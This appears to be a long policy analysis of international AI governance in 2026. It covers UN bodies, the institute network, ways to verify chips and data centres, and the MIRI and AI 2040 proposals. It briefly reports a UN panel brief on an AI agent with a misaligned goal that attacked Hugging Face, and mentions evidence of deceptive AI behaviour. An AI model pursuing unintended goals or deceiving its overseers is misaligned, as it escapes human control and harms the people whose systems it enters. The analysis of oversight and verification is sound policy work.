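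In 2023, Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because each state signs an agreement to admit them, in most cases as a condition of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the agency's board finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. But the rules are strictest for countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open.

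An AI agency with the IAEA's terms of access would have full access in Kenya, but in the United States and China it would see only what those governments chose to show. The IAEA is good evidence that a standing inspectorate can police countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, but not that one could police countries that have kept them.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for pooling research, though it has no authority over anyone outside it. Twelve governments founded it in 1954 because none wanted to pay for large accelerators alone, and its members contribute according to their national income. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. This model suits AI less well, because companies already own the computers, armies want the results, and publishing a frontier model would make it available to terrorists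 as well. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety tests would fit better. Klein and Patrick expect any such laboratory to be expensive, and would first find out which research gaps it could fill.

The IAEA also offers help with reactors, medicine and farming to states that renounce nuclear weapons. Governments could similarly offer computing power or testing skills to countries that accept common AI safety rules. The offer would not sway the United States or China, which don't need the help, but it might influence countries where developers could otherwise move.

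So far the UN mostly offers training. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that a UN-supported network had 27 centres of excellence across five regions and that he had proposed a global fund (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The centres could also improve safety by helping countries test AI models themselves instead of relying on developers' claims.

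### What exists in late 2026

The entries for the two UN bodies below follow the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Funding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess the evidence on AI outside the military | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Staff support from existing UN resources | A report in July 2026 and a brief in September |
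| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Let governments compare policies and build common ground | All UN member states, alongside companies, scientists and civil society | Staff support from existing UN resources | A two-day session in Geneva in July 2026 |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Make tests of advanced AI comparable | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024, without China | Each government pays for its own institute | Joint tests of AI models |
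| AI summits | Chosen by each host | Governments and companies that the host invites | Mostly the host | Declarations and a yearly scientific report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's proposal) | Coordinate AI rules and development | Open to all countries, according to China | Not announced when China proposed it | None when China proposed it |

The General Assembly created the two UN bodies by consensus in August 2025, but it appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Americans still serve on the panel. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two of them, along with a Russian, for a term that ends in February 2029.

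The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so the panel can study an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory but not an AI weapon that starts a war. The mandate also excludes the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. The panel does not set or enforce rules.

Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The richer countries largely won. Governments do not approve the panel's findings, as they do the IPCC's, and neither does the UN. This lets the panel work fast, but a government can ignore a finding it dislikes because it never endorsed it. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of the technology industry, because four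 of its forty members have their main jobs at large American firms.

The UN scientific panel's first report appeared on 1 July and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. It also said that governments need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence only when it is too late. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the report at length. Its article *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". Officials who would distrust such a claim from an American laboratory may find it easier to accept from a UN panel.

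The brief of 21 September was a better test of speed. It covered the attack on Hugging Face and came out less than four weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

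The panel synthesises existing research and cannot demand a company's records, so a brief like this depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to release. Oweke notes that briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* overstated this by saying that governments must treat AI safety as a collective security matter.

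Funding is a weakness, because the founding resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". When a journalist asked Guterres how that would work while the UN was talking about running out of money by July, he said he was sure there would be many ways to find funding, a UN transcript shows. The panel still delivered its *Preliminary Report* in July, and its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the report's web page.

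The network of institutes does more technical work than either UN body. Its members have tested the same models to find out why their results differ. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Werbach describes how the Trump administration narrowed the institutes' agenda to cybersecurity and alignment, meaning whether systems do what their makers intend. That agenda still covers several of the gravest dangers. The larger gap is that China, which has set up a counterpart institution, does not belong to the network.

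The AI summits began with catastrophic risks, the subject of Britain's 2023 meeting, but have since moved away from them. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026 after Seoul and Paris, took AI's "impact" as its theme and heavily emphasised access and development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. A text with obligations would have got far less support. The most durable product of the series is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads.

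China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested basing it there. He presented it as a way to coordinate fragmented rules and help developing countries share in the technology. The announcement included no charter, budget or list of members. China had yet to set the terms that would determine whether the organisation would do any of the five jobs.

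### What governments want from these bodies

Trump's remarks in Shenzhen against global regulation of AI echoed his administration's earlier position. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council. American companies have the most to lose from world rules, and Washington would have one vote among 193 in writing them. But the United States still belongs to the network of institutes and endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It seems to object only to international bodies that could bind it. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen, which is fuller on this point than the Xinhua report, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

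China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), the law professor Xiao Junyong argues that China and the United States should coordinate in multilateral forums as well as bilaterally, and recognise each other's standards. He thinks this is feasible because lawmakers in both countries already have similar concerns, including data protection, algorithmic discrimination and the safety of minors.

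Critics see this as strategic. Developing countries form a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them buy Chinese technology. Companies and campaigners who might criticise Beijing also have less say in a body made up of governments. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on sharing AI skills that called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which can easily be used to argue against American chip controls. Klein and Patrick point to increasingly bitter elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as a sign of how hard states already compete for such posts.

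Even if all of this is true, the proposals need not be bad for other countries, which may want cheap models and training whatever China's motives. A fairer test is whether Beijing would let an international body examine Chinese models on the same terms as American ones. Werbach expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as Washington turns away from them, but says these organisations may then matter less.

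The European Union is the most willing to accept binding rules, having written its own, but its members do not always act together. In September the president of the European Commission and the German chancellor backed a new international institution for frontier AI, but France, Italy and Poland did not join them, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico.

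India and Russia joined a 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies that favoured a central role for the UN, but they want different things from that role. India wants access to chips, data and models, and a voice for poorer countries in writing the rules. Russia has little frontier AI to protect but wants to stay free to use AI in war. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

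Smaller states worry about depending on others for AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that inequality would grow if the ability to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She wants local infrastructure and training so that countries keep their sovereignty. Her government would gain little from rules on frontier AI that didn't address these concerns.

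### Several bodies and different rules

Klein and Patrick think a single agency is neither likely nor desirable when aims are this far apart. In the regime complex they describe, separate bodies handle separate jobs, each with the members its job requires. Climate policy works this way, with a scientific panel, several treaties, development banks, funds and alliances of cities, none of which has authority over the rest. The arrangement can start without a treaty, which matters because the US Senate rarely approves one, and if governments block one body, others can carry on.

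The drawbacks are gaps and duplication, and a state that dislikes one body's answer can take its question to another. Klein and Patrick regard cyberspace as a warning, because rivalry among the major powers has left its governance badly fragmented. AI governance already has some duplication. Bengio leads one international scientific report and co-chairs the panel that writes another. On 9 November governments and AI companies met in Paris and promised to test powerful models and share warnings of serious incidents, according to the newsletter *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), which relays Agence France-Presse. Two weeks later, in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to share lessons from serious incidents and make their tests comparable.

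Different bodies will produce different sets of rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that this need not matter if the rules have an equivalent effect. Turbov's project at Cambridge's Bennett School examined 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. He expected the bodies to split into camps, but found that they agreed on what rules should achieve and disagreed on how to achieve it.

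Turbov's main example is transparency. APEC texts rely on officials who make the final decision. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wants people told when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov argues that each approach lets people examine and contest a decision, so governments could recognise one another's rules without copying them. He also expects such agreement to outlast negotiated deals, because it comes from shared problems rather than goodwill between leaders.

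His evidence shows that institutions write down similar aims, but not that people in both Jakarta and Nairobi can get a bad decision overturned. Klein and Patrick similarly point out that official principles all use words such as "trustworthy" and "fair" while the laws beneath them differ.

Equivalence is also easier to accept when a failure harms only the country responsible. A country that explains its AI decisions badly harms its own citizens, but one that tests badly for whether AI can help with pathogens may put everyone at risk. Governments would then need to know that two different tests are about equally strict, and they may not be able to tell from the scores alone. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will report a score of 20 per cent, while those who allow ten and count any success will report 89 per cent, because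 the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A government that set its limit at 50 per cent would release the model under the first procedure and block it under the second. The network of institutes exists to find such differences, so China's absence from it is a serious drawback.

### Without the two powers, or with only them

In September 2026 a group of leaders tried to start a broader effort without waiting for the United States or China. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) three days before Trump received Xi at the White House. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), puts the group at 22 leaders from 20 countries, though news reports often said 22 countries.

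They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

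The world leaders' call for global oversight creates no agency and names no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and neither India nor Russia was on the first list of signatories. If only the signatories joined an inspectorate, it would have very few frontier developers to inspect.

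The signatories still have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates host data centres that both powers' companies want to use. The host countries could require a safety test before a model runs there. But most of the chips in those data centres are American, so the United States could punish a host that demanded too much.

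DCNews reports that Stubb prefers a body inside the UN but wants to leave its form open, so that nobody rejects it merely over its form. Støre hopes the G7 will take up the idea, and the G20 too when Britain chairs it. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but still includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the EU.

The civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks a world agreement is the wrong place to start. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking. This approach doesn't need China's consent, but it would reach American developers at home only if the US government were willing, and Chinese developers only if they sell in Europe.

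Guterres has asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. UN members could agree on common terms, a reporting form and help with testing by then. Enforcement would be harder because the Security Council is the UN body that can impose binding measures on states, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

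A deal between the two powers alone would cover most frontier developers from the start, but other countries would have no say in it and no duty to uphold it. Guterres has argued that a small group of powerful actors should not monopolise the governance of AI. Besides raising concerns about fairness, a limit that binds only two countries would give developers a reason to move to a third.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how such a deal could spread. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks, and nearly every state eventually joined. India called the treaty discriminatory, did not join, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

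If an AI agreement began between Washington and Beijing, other countries would probably make the same demand for something in return, and the two governments would have less time to meet it. A bomb programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, while a country that wants a strong AI model can start from one already released. Warnings about incidents would be the easiest thing to share early. If the two governments opened their warning channel to any country whose systems an AI agent had entered, Australia would have a reason to support it.

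## Could each side check that the other keeps its word?

A government that receives a warning about a stray AI agent can often check it, because the agent is in its own systems. A limit on what each country may build is harder to check, because neither government can see what is being trained or run in the other's data centres, whether in Texas or Inner Mongolia. To trust such a limit, each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping it.

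Developers improve AI with better algorithms, more data and more compute, and most proposals for verification start with compute. A researcher can memorize an algorithm and a data set fits on a few disks, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for months. Chips also come from very few factories. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could try to measure electricity use instead, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has far more uses unrelated to AI.

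Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to the California-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study. If an agreement also banned some kinds of research, inspectors would need to check whether anyone was still doing it.

### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. They took eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development, sorted the measures by the problem each would solve, and asked whether those measures would still work as the facilities got smaller. They divide the task into three problems:

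- making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared;
- making sure that nobody uses the chips at monitored sites for forbidden work.

The eight proposals say most about the monitored sites and much less about new or hidden chips.

Tracking new chips looks manageable. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Once tracking worked, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement.

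Epoch AI counted 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were all as fast as Nvidia's H100, they could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world total, although it looked only for large ones.

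The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick, shows how slow a search can be. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. American agents and Singapore police later checked Megaspeed's premises. In November 2026 the American investigation was still open, and Singapore and Malaysia were still looking into whether chips routed through Malaysia had gone elsewhere. These governments were willing to help one another, whereas inspectors under a US-China agreement would need similar help from a rival.

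American officials can learn a lot from Nvidia's sales records, but those records cover a shrinking share of China's chips. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). It expects the foreign share to fall to 21 per cent, from 34 per cent a year earlier. To count Chinese-made chips, American officials would need access to Chinese factories or would have to trust Chinese declarations. Export controls that push Chinese companies towards domestic chips therefore make China's chips harder to count later. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part of an agreement between them.

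### Finding the data centres

Researchers measure the size of an AI site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on its small building. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial property.

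Each H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about one kilowatt. The site's power use is therefore

10,000 × 1 kW = 10,000 kW = 10 MW,

roughly the average consumption of 8,000 American homes.

To work out how much training such a site could do, suppose that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use, and that they get 40 per cent of this in practice. The site then performs

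10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second,

or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed total, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The table shows how long the site would take to reach different totals.

| Total training calculations | Time for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (strictest of the four proposals) | 3 days |
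| 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ (close to the threshold in several countries' rules and drafts) | 9½ months |
| 10²⁷ (the two loosest proposals) | 8 years |

The usefulness of satellite images depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit on computing. A site just too small for satellites to find would take about eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, so satellites would be a strong safeguard at that level. The same site could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

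The American chip rule of November 2026 applies at about 750 H200s and above, which calculate at about the same speed as the same number of H100s. That is less than a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. Washington can set the threshold this low because it relies on suppliers to know their customers, not on satellites to find the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones. His test shows that sites above 10 megawatts can be detected, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even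 hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to hide. They say they haven't studied concealment enough to be confident about this range.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is inside. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, which was probably too low. Many of them store files or run websites.

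### Confirming what a declared site is doing

Baker and colleagues studied how inspectors could check how a site was being used once they knew about it. They reviewed the research, interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security and chip design, and searched each method for weaknesses. Their RAND working paper had not been through formal peer review. It covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

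In their scheme, companies confidentially declare their large collections of chips and what they do with them. Inspectors then check four things:

1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. It followed the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
3. The declared sites did no other large piece of work.
4. There are no large undeclared sites.

Baker and colleagues find six largely separate ways for each side to check that the other keeps its word. One uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip could sign a digital certificate stating which code and data had produced a model, which would give inspectors the most complete view of the chip's work. But researchers have repeatedly found holes in the security features of ordinary commercial chips, and nobody can repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000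 each would cost $120 billion.

Two of the layers use separate devices that technicians could add to existing data centres. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Computers that both sides trusted could then repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. Sensors would measure physical signals such as power use. If the declared work explained only 60 per cent of the electricity the chips had used, inspectors would ask about the rest.

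The other three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, all of which rely on people. A large AI project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and neither list is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres.

A set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones. A government that wanted to cheat would look at the 30. If inspectors added two independent methods for finding hidden sites, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, their overall chance would rise to

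1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 82.5 per cent.

That result holds only if the methods are independent. A state that can keep a project secret from its own citizens might also be good at hiding it from foreign spies, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Baker and colleagues described a plausible answer to every weakness they found in the six layers. This is encouraging, but they were assessing designs on paper. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

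Some of that engineering has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in H200 chips as they train models, run trained models and do work unrelated to AI. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also tries to identify a chip's work from physical signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but gives only a schematic design.

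Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored sites, because inspectors who couldn't tell what the chips were doing could have the power cut off. This is technically possible, but politically it requires the American or Chinese government to let foreigners help decide when one of its most valuable data centres loses power.

### Detecting forbidden research

Because researchers keep finding ways to do more with each chip, some proposals would restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, but leaves open which research they should cover. Scher works at MIRI, which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. He compiled 28 measures, drawing on precedents from other fields and on how AI research works, and ranked them informally by cost and benefit.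 He says five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

Much AI research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of those innovations with less than the computing power of eight H100 chips. Satellites can reliably detect a site more than a thousand times that size. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips as small as eight.

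Detecting secret research would be difficult, but two facts help. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need enough chips to become easier to notice. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Inspectors at large declared sites could review new training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to use those sites to scale up secret research.

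Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most reliable means of detecting secret projects. He suggests copying the reward scheme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. For declared companies, he prefers automated review of their code, with a human looking only when the software finds something suspicious.

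Whistleblowing would probably give China more assurance than it would give the United States, because a Chinese engineer who suspected a secret project would have nobody independent at home to tell. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers might therefore not give Washington the minimum security it needs. Automation could weaken this method in both countries, because a project in which AI systems do most of the research would have fewer people who could report it.

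The measures include monitoring software on researchers' computers, checks before publication and lie detectors, which a government could also use against its critics or to suppress legitimate science. Scher recommends safeguards. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could both test ideas and run AI systems that do the research.

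### Proof without giving away secrets

Coe and Vaynman point out that an inspection may reveal enough to help a rival. This problem is especially serious for AI because a stolen model is so easy to use. A good check would reveal only whether a company had kept the rules.

Counting chips reveals fairly little secret information, because an inspector can read a serial number without learning what the chip calculates. But the total still shows how much computing power a country has, which may indicate who is ahead. A list of sites could also help a rival choose targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

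Checks on how a site uses its chips are more likely to expose secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to protect them. While a company trains a model, equipment at its data centre would produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. The string reveals nothing about the code or data, but anyone who later sees the originals can check that they match it.

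The company would then take the originals to a neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and guard. Computers there would confirm the match, run the agreed tests and report whether the company had complied. Inspectors who received only yes-or-no answers would learn almost nothing about how to copy the model, because each answer is a single bit of information and the files of a large model contain trillions of bits.

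Both governments would have to trust the neutral centre's hardware and software, and nobody has built such a centre. A company would also have to trust that the tests look only for violations, unless it knows exactly what they contain, in which case it can prepare a model to pass them. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how much information can leave the centre, so that even a test designed to collect other information could reveal little.

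Military data centres are even harder to check, because just knowing when a site is busy might reveal an operation. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could examine the chips without seeing new weapons.

### What is ready and what is years away

The methods that require the least from the other side are the closest to ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides ten methods into those a state can use by itself, those that require the other state's permission, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Satellites and spies are in the first group, and a state could use them to monitor any agreement immediately. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), but a foreign government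 would have to trust those records.

| Check | What it can show | What it may reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Location and size | Available now |
| Sales records and chip inspections | Who owns chips and where they are | Total computing power | Partly available; old chips are a problem |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Available soon; reliability unclear |
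| Power sensors | Whether declared work explains a site's activity | When a site is busy | Experimental |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches declared work | Model contents, unless a sealed device analyses the data | At the design stage |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model | Very little, if they work | Early versions exist; stronger ones need years |
| Neutral data centre | Whether a model meets the rules | Very little, if both sides can trust it | Nobody has built one |

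Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres do, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new security features would take years to reach enough chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about separate devices, because precise checks might require one for every AI chip, which would mean making and fitting millions. Engineers may be able to build a working device in months, but testing it against skilled attackers and installing it in two rival countries would take far longer.

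These estimates come from a small group of specialists and are not independent. Miles Brundage helped to write both reports, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford-led report by Harack and colleagues. Serious effort had also barely begun when they wrote. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading family of monitoring devices, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

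Early versions of some tools exist. Several chip designers have introduced or announced features that let two parties run a calculation without seeing each other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Such a test is much easier between a company and a friendly government than between Washington and Beijing, because the company and the government can both trust the chip's maker.

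### Why human control of weapons is harder to check

Bessent says Trump and Xi pledged in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Five years of work would make that pledge only slightly easier to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as moving from "Very limited" to "Limited" over that period, while rules on data centres go from "No" to "Yes".

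Inspectors can check a chip count because the chips stay in one place long enough to be examined, but the military pledge is about how people make a decision, perhaps in a few seconds during a battle. The same drone might be able to attack with or without an officer's approval, depending on its software. An inspector who examined it in peacetime would learn what it could do that day, but not how a commander would use it in a war.

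Most of the methods for checking data centres don't cover AI in weapons. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. A weapon may carry its own chip, and it moves, so inspectors can't attach a sensor to a building and come back later to check it.

Secrecy makes inspecting these weapons harder than inspecting a commercial data centre. To check whether an officer had real control over a strike, inspectors would want to know what the machine recommended, how quickly it did so and when a human could stop it. An enemy would want the same information to defeat the weapon. A neutral computer that gave inspectors only a yes or no might protect some of it, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as human involvement, which they have not done.

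The pledge also tolerates much less error than a limit on computing power, which still roughly holds if inspectors miss one chip in a hundred. Ten years of good inspections are little help if an army keeps humans in charge of every exercise during that time and then lets a machine begin a major attack.

An army could keep a sealed digital record of approvals, using the same kind of commitment that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres, and open the relevant part after an incident. Opening it might help settle whether a particular strike was a malfunction. But the record would show only that an officer had pressed a button, not whether the officer had enough time or information to refuse.

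## What would a binding limit on frontier AI contain, and how long could it hold?

A binding limit on frontier AI would have to specify which systems are banned, who may change the rules, and what happens to a country that cheats or leaves. The United States and China have not negotiated such a limit, but two American research groups have written full proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until about 2040. Both plans would begin with an agreement between the United States and China.

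### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft of November 2025 comes from MIRI's technical governance team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They would let people keep using today's models but restrict the training of new ones, according to the total number of calculations the training takes:

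- above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the work;
- below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The upper threshold is low enough to stop developers from repeating the training of two models that anyone can already download. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better algorithms let developers do more each year with the same compute. For the same reason, the draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to check.

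Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, but only 18 days to perform 10²². The cap would keep small owners well below the forbidden range, but some could still train in the monitored range without approval.

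An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and other countries with power over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the agreement but only a few to sit on the council, so that the council can change the rules quickly.

The two powers would also keep gathering their own intelligence. A wary government would find this one of the easier parts to accept, because it would not have to take an international inspector's word.

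Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused. The researchers therefore propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and using export controls, sanctions and visa bans to put pressure on those that refuse. If that failed, the coalition would "disrupt" any forbidden project.

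Presumably a country that left the agreement would face the same treatment as one that never joined. The coalition could impose that on a small state, but nobody could impose it on the United States or China without risking war. If either founder left, it would still have its chips and engineers, and the other would have little choice but to resume development too.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, usually known by its subtitle, Plan A, on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about what its writers think governments should do. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it.

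In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side may audit. Companies continue training models below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In 2035 the two countries pause development at AI that matches the top human experts, then resume it in 2040.

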